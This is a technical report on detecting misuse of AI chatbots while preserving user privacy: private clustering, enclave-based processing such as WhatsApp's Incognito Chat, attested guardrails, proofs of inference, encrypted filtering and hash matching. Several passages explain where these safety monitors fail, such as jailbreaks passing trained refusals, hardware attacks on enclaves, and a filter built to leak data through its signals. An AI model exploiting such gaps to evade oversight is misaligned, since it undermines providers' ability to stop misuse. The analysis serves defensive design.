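Noise makes the descriptions vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's 62–70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both systems' descriptions averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

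Urania also loses topics. With no noise, it covered about 91% of the topics that the non-private system found. At the loosest private setting, where the parts of ε add up to 17, it covered 72% and produced about 3,700 clusters. At the strictest, where they add up to 5, it covered 8% and produced about 300. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared. Small clusters are the most likely to fall below the threshold, so rare kinds of misuse will probably disappear first.

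Even the strictest setting gives a weak formal guarantee. The table shows how often the alarm in the earlier example could ring when the data includes the offender's conversation, assuming that δ is zero and that the alarm rings 1% of the time without that conversation.

| ε | Where it applies | Highest possible chance of ringing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Google's 2026 study of image requests | 1.04% |
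| 1 | The example above | 2.7% |
| 5 | Urania's strictest setting in the 2025 tests | 99.3% |
| 17 | Urania's loosest setting in those tests | almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and the results at ε = 25 show that noise can hinder a real attack even when the formal guarantee is very weak. But a company that advertises differential privacy without stating its ε has promised very little. The company also has to say what the guarantee covers. Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, so for a user with ten conversations, the factor can be as high as *e*^(10ε). Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee covering all of a user's conversations to future work.

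### Stronger guarantees in 2026

A strong privacy guarantee can still allow useful results if the provider has enough data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to obtain about 800 clusters from 2.1 million Gemini conversations, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Clusters with fewer than 50 conversations were dropped, and nobody looked at a prompt or an image.

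Two things make such a low ε more practical. The noise needed to hide one conversation in a count is the same whether the count is a hundred or a million, so large clusters survive it easily. Random sampling also helps, because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the result. If a study includes each conversation with probability *q* and keeps the selection secret, the guarantee improves from ε to

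ln(1 + *q*(*e*^ε − 1)).

With a 1% sample, an ε of 1 becomes about 0.017. However, the image study examined popular uses such as marketing and teaching, and excluded conversations that fitted none of its categories. Misuse is rarer and often fits no category anyone has thought of, so the study doesn't show that Urania could find it under such a strict limit.

In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the rare categories. Analysts first write down the questions they want to answer. One model identifies the attributes of a conversation that matter for those questions, and another sorts the conversations into categories and keeps the categories common enough to pass a noisy threshold. A third model suggests categories that may be missing, using general knowledge instead of the conversations. Finally, the system releases a table of invented records whose statistics resemble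 those of the real data. Analysts can use this table to answer new questions without any further loss of privacy.

On real ChatGPT conversations, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier private method at answering questions with definite answers. For misuse, its main advantage is letting a provider include a category such as nerve agents even if too few people had asked about them to pass the threshold. The table might also show which kinds of requests occur together, which separate counts can't. But noise could still hide a category with only three conversations, and SHIP performed poorly on long conversations that kept changing topic.

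All these systems limit what the analysis reveals, but software still has to read every conversation in the sample. Liu and colleagues note that differential privacy doesn't address the risks of collecting the conversations in one place. According to Chen and colleagues, another Google system reduces some of those risks by having the model summarise conversations inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that is meant to stop the operator from reading its contents.

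## Running the model and the filter in sealed hardware

An enclave can hold the chat model as well as the software that summarises conversations. A provider that runs its model this way can answer prompts that its staff cannot read. Any misuse filter then has to run inside the enclave too, and the provider has to decide whether the filter may report anything outside it.

Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call this "operator-blind processing". It resembles end-to-end encryption, but the other end is an enclave in the provider's data centre instead of another person's phone. Users therefore have to trust the chip's maker and the enclave's software, which ordinary encrypted messaging does not require.

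### One exchange, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the system behind several AI features in WhatsApp. One exchange goes like this:

1. A server starts the enclave, which here is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A security processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of the startup software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. Each layer of software then checks the next. The machine also checks the Nvidia graphics processor that will run the model, and shuts down if that check fails.
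2. The user's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose.
3. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Meta's gateway receives the encrypted request without the address.
4. The phone sends a fresh random number. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and the chip signs an attestation.
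5. The phone checks the signature and the random number, and checks that the software's fingerprints carry a valid signature from a public log kept by Cloudflare. It rejects software that has expired or that Meta has revoked. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
6. The phone and the enclave agree on a key, and the phone sends the encrypted prompt. Software in the enclave decrypts it, one or more models process it, and the enclave encrypts the answer.
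7. The enclave discards the text. If the user continues the conversation, the phone sends the earlier turns again.

The fourth step ties the keys to the software. Let *m* be the fingerprint of the startup software, *PK* the enclave's public key, *r* the phone's random number, *e* the other evidence and *H* a hash function. The chip signs

(*m*, *H*(*PK*), *H*(*r*, *e*)).

The signing key comes from a secret built into the chip, and a chain of certificates connects it to an AMD root key that WhatsApp's developers have written into the app. The signature covers *H*(*PK*), so Meta can't pass off its own key as the enclave's, and it also covers *r*, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.

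Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software behaves well. A program that forwarded every prompt to an advertiser would pass all these checks if its fingerprint were in the log, so somebody also has to examine the logged software.

### Services that use enclaves

Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, launched an AI chat service called Confer in December 2025. Goodin (2026) reports in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that Confer runs entirely on open-source software, including its language models. Anyone can rebuild the published server software and check whether the result matches what the enclave attests.

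In March 2026 Marlinspike announced plans to integrate Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI, the assistant available in WhatsApp. Muffett reports the announcement in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* and predicts a "safety regulatory meltdown". Two months later Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode in which the company says it cannot read conversations with Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) doesn't mention Confer. It credits the mode's privacy to Private Processing, which Meta had announced before Confer existed.

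Until then, WhatsApp had used Private Processing only for tasks such as summarising messages and suggesting wording. Unlike messages between users, questions to Meta AI reached Meta's servers in readable form. Incognito Chat supported only text at launch, and it doesn't save conversations.

In June 2024, Apple had announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests too demanding for its devices. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. Apple designs the chips in its servers, and Google designs the processors that run its models, so their users depend on one company for both the service and much of the hardware. Meta buys its chips from AMD and Nvidia, so it could forge an attestation only with a chip maker's help or by breaking the hardware's security.

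Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lets the customer run the program that checks the attestation. With AMD chips, this program itself verifies the evidence. With Intel chips, it relies on a service run by Intel, so the chip's maker also decides whether the evidence is valid.

Some services that advertise encryption work differently. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, processes each new prompt as plain text on Proton's servers, although Goodin describes it as end-to-end encrypted. Anyone who controlled those servers could read prompts as they arrived. Proton does encrypt saved chats, so neither it nor someone who stole the files could read them later. For live prompts, Lumo's users depend on Proton's promise not to log or read them, much as a business with ZDR depends on its provider's promise.

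### The cost in speed

Sealed hardware slows a large model very little. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré timed models on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with and without its protected mode. On average across batches of 1 to 128 requests, protected mode reduced throughput by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. A provider with 1,000 processors would need about three more to make up for a 0.3% loss.

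The slowdown is proportionally smaller for larger models. The graphics processor calculates at normal speed in either mode, and the delay comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between it and the main processor. A larger model does more calculation per transfer, so the transfers take up a smaller share of the time.

A separate safety classifier is usually a small model, and small models slow down the most in sealed hardware. In batches of 4 to 16 requests, the 3-billion-parameter model ran about 28.5% slower. A probe that reads the main model's activations needs no second model, so it should avoid most of this slowdown.

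Each chat also began with a fixed delay of two to six seconds while the phone or laptop checked the attestation. The slowdown rose significantly in batches of 32 or more, which Biderman and colleagues consider not typical of interactive chat. Their test used a research prototype on a single graphics processor, while the largest commercial models run on many at once. The results are good evidence that enclaves are practical for medium-sized models, but they don't establish how much enclaves would slow the most capable ones.

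### A filter whose verdict stays inside

Meta's launch announcement for Incognito Chat does not mention misuse. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the assistant would refuse problematic questions or steer the conversation elsewhere, according to ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*. A model can be trained to refuse without giving Meta access to the conversation, but trained refusals did little to stop jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests.

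Private Processing probably also has a separate filter. Meta writes that some models in the enclave may classify their inputs. Its list of logged software includes "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database", and users can obtain a report that covers "integrity models". Meta generally uses "integrity" for its work against abuse. But it doesn't say what these models look for or what happens when a score crosses a threshold.

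Christakis and Swire say that Meta runs Llama Guard 2, Llama Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2 in the enclave. This list is weak evidence about Incognito Chat, because it comes from a Meta post about Llama 3, an older model, and CyberSec Eval 2 is a set of tests for developers rather than a filter for live traffic. Their general account is more plausible. They say the enclave generates the refusal, encrypts it and sends it to the user, and Meta's ordinary systems never receive the prompt or the verdict.

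In Meta's Private Processing, a flag can change the answer but can't start an investigation, because the system is designed to hide the classifier's result from Meta. The amount of data the classifier exchanges with the program that coordinates the models could reveal that result, so Meta designed the system to hide the size of that traffic from its staff too. OpenAI's PSP, by contrast, is designed to send the company a category and a severity.

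As with any filter that stores nothing, a harmless user who is wrongly blocked loses only an answer, and an attack that the filter misses leaves no record. Christakis and Swire expect the company to improve its models with public and synthetic data and with conversations that users choose to report, but they think it will be slower to find unusual failures.

Some information does leave the enclave:

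- Log entries that match a list of approved patterns, which must contain no user data.
- Technical records, such as a request number and a type of error.
- Numerical counters and measures of how busy the machine is.
- Web searches, which the model writes from the user's prompt.

The counters could include a running total of refused requests. Meta could then see that attacks were increasing without seeing who was behind them, but it doesn't disclose whether it collects such a total.

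Web searches reveal much more, because the enclave sends Meta up to five queries per prompt in plain text, each up to 100 characters long, and Meta passes them to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query can contain a name or an unusual combination of details. Meta could in principle scan these queries for signs of weapons work, but it still might not know which account to close. Users can also turn web search off, and anyone planning a crime has good reason to.

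The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* defends Meta's decision to give up human review of flagged conversations, arguing that this limits what Meta can know, sell or later hand over. The argument is strong when the model can do little harm, but weaker when the model could give real help with a cyberattack, because the same limit hides the attacks that the filter missed.

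### Noticing an abusive account

WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports that, according to Meta, WhatsApp can see only that an account has used Incognito Chat. Meta's technical paper describes no procedure for banning someone who misuses the service.

Meta can limit use by restricting how many anonymous credentials it issues to an account, since each credential works only a fixed number of times. This could slow down someone who sends thousands of automated attempts, but it wouldn't affect someone who needs ten good answers.

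Christakis and Swire suggest that a temporary block after repeated attempts to get around the safeguards could also operate inside the enclave. But Private Processing handles each request independently, and its only record of earlier attempts is the conversation the phone sends, so a user can clear that record by starting a new chat. A lasting block would need a counter on the phone or a sealed record that survives between chats, and Meta doesn't describe either.

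User reports help less in AI chat than in messaging. When someone sends a threat on WhatsApp, the recipient can report it, which gives Meta the text. In a chat with an AI model, the only person present is the one who might be misusing it. Users may report a harmful answer they didn't want, but they are unlikely to report one they asked for.

Evidence can also come from outside the service. Police might find a conversation on a seized phone, or a fraud victim might identify the account that contacted them. WhatsApp could then close the account without decrypting anything. This may stop further misuse, but the harm has often happened by then.

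Because nothing is saved between chats, the filter also can't detect a task split over separate conversations. This could change if WhatsApp adds memory; Cathcart told WIRED that WhatsApp might let users keep conversations within Private Processing. Software in the enclave could then check the saved history for the parts of an attack, as the Magnet system does, and refuse to supply the last part.

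The enclave could also send Meta a warning about the account. Attestation would let researchers confirm that the software could send such warnings, but Meta couldn't check the conversations of the people flagged. For rare kinds of misuse, most of those people would be innocent.

Confer seems to have even fewer safeguards. openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the code page for Confer's server software, lists an operating system, graphics drivers, a program that runs language models and a proxy, but no safety classifier. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* warns that the free version's model may decline some questions, including ones that would be censored in China, and notes that paying customers can choose other models. The refusals therefore come from whoever trained each model, and some have nothing to do with preventing harm.

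However, monitoring Confer would also prevent less misuse. If it runs only models that anyone can download, a determined attacker can run the same models at home without a filter. Incognito Chat runs a model whose files Meta keeps private, so the misuse its filter misses matters more.

Apple and Google described neither a misuse filter inside the enclave nor a way to identify an abusive account when they announced their systems.

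| Service | Can the operator read live prompts? | Safeguard against misuse | How it might notice an abusive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incognito Chat | Not by design | Trained refusals and probably a filter in the enclave | Heavy use, or evidence from outside |
| Confer | Not by design | Trained refusals; no filter among the listed parts | Presumably heavy use; no procedure described |
| Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute | Not by design | No filter described at launch | No procedure described at launch |
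| Lumo | Yes, its servers process plain text | Could run an ordinary filter | Could link requests to an account |

### The same hardware for two secrets

Enclaves can also protect the model from its users and from the company that hosts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties that may not trust one another: the model's owner, the user, and the company that provides the computers. The owner wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secret, and the user wants the same for the prompts and answers.

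To protect the weights, the owner stores them encrypted. When an enclave starts, it sends its attestation to a key management system, which checks that the software is the approved version and then releases the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open. The decrypted weights exist only inside the enclave. For models that the most capable state attackers might try to steal, the research organisation RAND recommends also generating the key in the enclave and never letting it leave.

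Protecting the weights in the enclave helps prevent misuse, because a thief who had them could run the model without the provider's filters. The enclave therefore benefits the provider and the public, regardless of how well it protects users' privacy.

A service can use sealed hardware to protect the model's weights and still leave users' prompts exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which the hosting company decrypts each prompt before forwarding it to the enclave, so the host can read everything the user writes even though the weights stay secret. A provider that advertises "confidential computing" may be protecting only the weights. To find out, a customer has to ask where the prompt is first decrypted and who can check the attestation.

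Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say that the program inside must do nothing with the weights or the prompts beyond what is strictly necessary to answer the request. A filter that only blocks fits this rule fairly easily, but one that sends out a warning needs an exception, which all three parties would have to know about. They recommend letting every party inspect the program's source code. Each party should also be able to build the program independently and compare the result with the version in use, because whoever controls the build could otherwise add a hidden function.

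The risks they list fall into two groups. Some come from the components that every such system relies on, and include faulty chips, tampered deliveries and stolen signing keys. The rest come from mistakes by the company that builds the service, such as leaving a debugging mode switched on or letting an old enclave with a known flaw still obtain keys. Either kind of failure can expose both the model and the conversations, so keeping them in the same enclave makes it a more valuable target.

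### Attacks on the hardware

The most serious recent attacks on enclaves require access to the machine. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, an attack announced in October 2025. The attackers place a device between the main processor and its memory and record the encrypted data passing between them. The processor always encrypts the same value at the same memory address the same way, so repeated values produce repeated patterns. The researchers used these patterns to extract the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave.

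The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attackers also needed physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That answer is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers in another country, but less reassuring for a chat user, because the company that promised not to read the conversations also has the easiest physical access to the servers.

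Side-channel attacks extract information from the enclave without breaking its encryption. In Prime and Probe, a program fills a small, fast memory that it shares with the enclave, waits, and then checks which of its entries have disappeared. The pattern reveals which parts of memory the enclave used, and sometimes what it was working on. AMD also excludes these attacks from its guarantee, so Meta has to defend against them in software.

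Meta also acknowledges that its H100 graphics processors don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. For protection, it relies partly on the speed of these connections and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them. It is considering newer Nvidia hardware that encrypts the links.

Anonymous routing makes all these attacks harder to aim at a particular person. The system assigns a machine without knowing who is asking, so an attacker inside Meta can't choose whose conversations to read. But the protection weakens with use. If an attacker controlled 1% of the machines and the system picked a machine at random for each session, a user would have about a 63% chance of being assigned a compromised machine at least once in 100 sessions. The attacker would still have to work out from the text whose conversation it was.

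An outside audit by the security company Trail of Bits reported 28 issues in Private Processing, according to Christakis and Swire. Eight were of high severity, and one could have let a malicious host read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before release. Another firm, NCC Group, confirmed from the source code that the message-summarising service keeps nothing, but noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not working together. NCC Group's review predates Incognito Chat.

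### Trusting the next update

The software that an auditor examined may not be the software running today. Meta releases a new version of its base system about once a week, and phones accept it if the log's signature is valid and the other checks pass. Nobody outside Meta has to review it first. The log makes it hard for Meta to use a harmful version in secret, but such a version could still run until someone notices it.

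In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon reported that much of this log seemed unused. Of the 40 sections it examined, 30 were still at their first entry and 10 had never been started, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. With weekly releases, some of those sections should have contained many entries. As TechRepublic points out, this raises doubts about whether outside checks were working at the time, but doesn't show that Meta could read conversations.

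The filter is hard to inspect even with a complete log. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs that run in the enclave, sometimes after a delay while it fixes a security flaw, but it keeps the models and their system prompts (standing instructions) private. The log contains fingerprints of both, so researchers can see that Meta has replaced a classifier but can't examine what the new one was trained to catch. If an update widened the filter from weapons to political speech, researchers could see from the new fingerprint that something had changed, but not what.

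## Proving what a filter does, and filtering without seeing the text

A provider may promise that its filter looks only for bomb-making and malware. If nobody outside the company can check that promise, it is worth little to users. Attestation solves only part of the problem. A cautious user would want proof of four things:

- which filter checked the request
- that every user gets the same filter
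- what the filter targets
- what the filter sends out, and to whom

The "only" in the promise is especially hard to prove. Evidence that a named filter ran doesn't show that no other program read the text, and a provider that can decrypt a request can scan it again later. The provider can rule this out only if it can't read the text outside software that others have checked, either because an enclave holds the only key or because the text stays encrypted throughout.

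### Published code and public logs

The method with the least overhead is to publish the filter's source code with exact instructions for building it. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same file, byte for byte, so researchers can check the enclave's fingerprint against their own build, as they can with Confer. Making builds reproducible takes developers some effort but doesn't slow down requests.

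To show that everyone gets the same filter, the provider enters each version's fingerprint in a public log that only allows additions. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In a log of *n* entries, a phone can check one entry against the root with about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a million entries.

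If a provider built a special filter for one journalist, the journalist's phone would reject it unless the provider entered it in the log, where others could notice it. The log's operator could still show that journalist a different log, so independent monitors have to compare the roots that different users receive.

These methods work well for ordinary programs, whose source code a researcher can read. But a classifier consists mostly of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from billions of numbers whether it reacts to nerve agents or to trade unions, so someone has to test it to find out.

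### Attesting a named filter

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets the developer of an AI agent prove to strangers that a particular filter checked its answers:

1. The developer puts an open-source filter and a small controlling program in an enclave, which records their fingerprint.
2. The developer then loads the agent, whose instructions stay secret. The controlling program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter.
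3. For each answer, the enclave signs the fingerprint together with a hash of the prompt and the answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published software.

Signing took about 98 milliseconds and checking took 5. The enclave made the filter and the agent 25–38% slower, and the computer that hosted it cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one. The researchers simulated 210 attempts to alter the filter, the answer or the attestation, and the check detected all of them.

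However, the proof doesn't show that the filter works well. One attested filter was Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters. On a public set of chats, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its flags were wrong. The researchers also ran it through another company's API, so the attestation covered only the code that called the API. Users had to trust that company to run the right model, and their text left the enclave.

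*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves to prove how a model performs. An auditor and a provider load the model, the test program and the test questions into an enclave, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. The provider doesn't have to hand over the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the questions. Users can check that the model they are talking to is the one the auditor tested. The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1, but an auditor could test a misuse filter the same way.

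For example, the auditor could feed the filter *n* lawful messages about strikes. If it flags none of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it flags less than about 3/*n* of such messages, which is 0.1% for 3,000 messages. This result doesn't apply to other kinds of message. A filter trained to react to one union leader's name would pass this test unless the auditor happened to include that name.

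### Proofs that need no special hardware

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A cryptographic proof of inference, which shows that a model produced a given output, does not require trusting the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the filter's weights without revealing them. It then runs the filter and computes a proof that the verdict follows from those weights and the prompt. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the verdict, without needing the weights. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the fact that the verdict follows from the committed weights and the prompt.

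Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a classic test for that. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

(*r*ᵀ*A*)*B* = *r*ᵀ*C*.

For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. If the arithmetic uses about two billion possible values, a wrong *C* has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate methods, but they also rely on random checks.

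These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof cost about 6.4 cents and took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At the same rate per parameter, a filter the size of Llama Guard 3 would need about 23 seconds for the same number of tokens.

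The choice of proof system can matter more than model size. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, on only 16 tokens, using a different proof system and ordinary processors.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that also hides the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times compared with running the model. According to Merbaum and colleagues, for a model with 400 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, proving one token took 58.8 seconds and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. FlashProve proves only one token by default, which is a serious limit for a chat answer, but a filter's verdict can be a single token.

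Chat users won't wait a minute for each verdict, but a provider could prove a random sample of verdicts afterwards. At 6.4 cents per proof, proving the verdicts on 100 million requests would cost $6.4 million, while proving one in 10,000 of them would cost $640. The provider would have to commit to all its verdicts before learning which ones it must prove. A sample of that size would almost certainly expose a provider that used a different filter on 0.1% of requests, but the chance of exposure would be only about 1% if the provider did so just for one journalist's 100 requests. Users would therefore need a right to demand proofs for their own requests.

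Proving what a filter does can also require changing the filter. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, whose results can vary slightly between computers, so Solberg's system proves the calculations of a version that uses only whole numbers. That version chose a different next token 13.7% of the time and scored 1.4 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A provider would have to set a filter's thresholds using the version it runs.

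Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. At 10,000 proofs a day, that would take about two days. The proofs therefore suit open-weight models, or auditors who are allowed to see the weights anyway.

Weaker checks can be much faster than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate number of a calculation, then reveals the numbers along one path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, whereas a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. But checking one path can miss a change elsewhere, and each check reveals some of the weights.

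If a model's weights are public, Maverick lets a laptop check each of the server's matrix multiplications and do the remaining steps itself. This adds almost no work for the server, and the laptop can generate and check 7 to 15 tokens a second from a model too large for it to run alone.

With all these proofs, the provider can still read the prompt, so none of them rules out a second, secret scan.

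### Filtering text that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with numbers it can't read. Adding or multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product of the originals. *AEGIS* (2026) describes how a server can use this to run a language model:

1. The user's device turns the text into numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by the model's weights. It replaces functions that need more than addition and multiplication with approximate polynomials.
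3. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget, after which errors would make the result unreadable. The server regularly runs a slow procedure called bootstrapping to restore the budget.
4. The device decrypts the result.

The delays are still far too long for live chat. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.36 minutes to process up to 128 tokens with BERT, a small language model often used for classification. This is the average for a batch of 256 texts, which would take about ten hours in total. *EncFormer* (2026) puts BERT's time on unencrypted text at about 4.5 milliseconds, so encryption makes it roughly 30,000 times slower. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tested a DNA classifier with 12 layers, the same number as BERT. Without batching, the classifier took 1.86 hours to process one 103-token input on one graphics processor.

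Multi-party computation spreads the work over several computers. The device splits each number *x* into a random number *x*₁ and the difference *x*₂ = *x* − *x*₁, calculated modulo a fixed number, and gives the parts to different computers. Neither part alone reveals anything about *x*. The computers can add such numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. The method therefore depends on a fast connection between the computers, and it keeps the text private only if their owners don't pool their parts.

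Many recent systems, including EncFormer, combine the two methods. *FESC* (2026), another hybrid, replaces the usual type of language model with one whose computation grows more slowly as texts get longer. It still took 77.3 minutes to classify a 2,048-token document.

| Method | Model and input | Time | Who could read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested filter (Jin and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, short chats | 0.55 seconds, against 0.42 without an enclave | Software in the enclave and, in this test, an outside API |
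| Full proof (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | The provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | 58.8 seconds for one token | The provider |
| Homomorphic encryption (*MOAI*) | About 110 million parameters, 128 tokens | 2.36 minutes on average, in batches of 256 | Only the user |
| Hybrid (*FESC*) | Document classifier, 2,048 tokens | 77.3 minutes | Only the user |

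Besides being slow, an encrypted filter gives no privacy if the chat model then processes the same text unencrypted. The provider would have to run the chat model on encrypted text too, and that model is far larger than the filter. Encrypted filtering makes more sense when the model runs on the user's own computer and another company supplies a secret filter.

With homomorphic encryption, the filter's verdict is also encrypted, and only the user's device can decrypt it. The provider then relies on the suspect's own device to report the verdict accurately. The user also doesn't know which filter the server ran. If the server checked for messages about labor strikes instead of weapons, the device might decrypt the result and send it back without anyone noticing. The user would therefore still need proof of which filter ran.

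### Matching known files

Private methods work much better for finding copies of known images. Services that look for CSAM use hash matching, which compares a picture's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. These fingerprints are usually perceptual hashes, which stay similar if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. A private version has to hide lawful pictures from the service and may also have to hide the list from users, since offenders could use the list to learn which files the service recognises.

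In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021) designed protocols for checking media against a public or a secret list. The user's device can do the matching if the list is public. If the list has to stay secret, the device and the server do the matching together, and the user doesn't learn the result.

A simpler textbook protocol shows how this is possible. Let *b*₁ to *b*ₙ be the hashes on the list, and let

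*P*(*x*) = (*x* − *b*₁)(*x* − *b*₂) … (*x* − *b*ₙ),

which is zero only if *x* is on the list.

1. The server multiplies out *P*, encrypts its coefficients with its own key and sends them to the phone.
2. The phone has a picture with hash *h*. It picks a random nonzero number *s* and calculates *s* · *P*(*h*) without decrypting the coefficients.
3. The server decrypts the answer. Zero means a match, and any other result is a random number that reveals nothing else about the picture.

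The protocol hides both the list and the result from the phone. But someone who modifies the phone's software can submit the hash of a harmless picture in place of the real one, so the protocol works only if the phone runs the right program.

Edited pictures are harder to match because the server has to determine whether two hashes differ in only a few bits. Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol for approximate matching took about 27 seconds to check one picture against a list of a million, and missed almost 17% of slightly altered pictures.

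The designs also differ in how much the server learns. IETF's *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* compares the two protocols above, which report on one picture at a time, with designs from Apple. In one Apple design, the server learns how many of a user's pictures match, but gets the data attached to those pictures only if the number passes a threshold.

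A threshold greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a user has 10,000 lawful pictures and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The chance of at least one false match is about 1%, but the chance of at least three is about one in six million. False matches aren't fully independent, though, because people often take several similar pictures.

None of this tells users what is on the list. A government could add a protest poster, and the protocol would search for it just as privately. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, therefore designed three public checks on a secret list:

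- Outside groups can certify that they approved the list that the service uses.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on it.
- Users eventually learn if a picture of theirs produced a false match.

They accept that technology can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software. A mathematical proof can show that a child-protection group signed the list, but not that the group examined it carefully or signed it freely.

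A provider could adapt all three checks to text filters. Outside groups could certify a classifier's commitment, the provider could prove that its filter allows a particular union leaflet, and the service could tell users about false flags after a delay. The second check would be much weaker for text, because the proof would cover only the leaflet's exact wording, while a classifier gives a result for every text that anyone might write.

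Hash matching only has to compare a file's fingerprint with those of files that people have already judged. A filter for new text has to make the judgement itself, often from context, which takes a much larger calculation. Hash matching can't replace that judgement, because it misses any image that nobody has reported, including one that an AI model has just generated.

### How much a safety signal reveals

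An enclave can also limit what leaves it, even if the filter inside is secret. Suppose a filter may report one of five categories at one of three levels of severity, or that it found nothing. That makes 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 possible signals, so each request reveals at most

log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

By comparison, a prompt of 1,000 ordinary characters is 8,000 bits before compression. The provider can enforce the limit by putting a short published program between the filter and the outside world. The program passes on only the 16 permitted values, and attestation shows that it is running. The program should send them at fixed times, because their timing could otherwise carry extra information.

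A filter working as intended would reveal much less than 4 bits per request. If it finds nothing in 99.9% of requests and divides the rest evenly among the other 15 signals, it reveals an average of about 0.015 bits per request. But a filter built to leak information could use all 4 bits. In 32 requests it could send 128 bits, enough for a 16-character password. It wouldn't need to store anything, because a chat service normally passes the earlier turns to the filter with each new message. However, the false alarms would be conspicuous, and a limit on signals per account would slow the leak.

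Even with a limit on bits, a filter can do a different kind of harm, because the number of bits measures how many possibilities the recipient can distinguish, not how much damage the answer can do. Suppose a company gives its 10,000 employees an AI assistant, and the filter sends out one bit per person, indicating whether that person has discussed a strike. The whole report would take up 1,250 bytes, less than a page of text, and management would know from it whom to watch.

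The provider therefore also has to limit what the filter detects. It has to define each of the five categories precisely, and outsiders have to test whether a fixed version of the classifier follows those definitions. If the provider published only the category names, it could retrain the filter to count labor strikes as "violence" and still send the same 16 signals.

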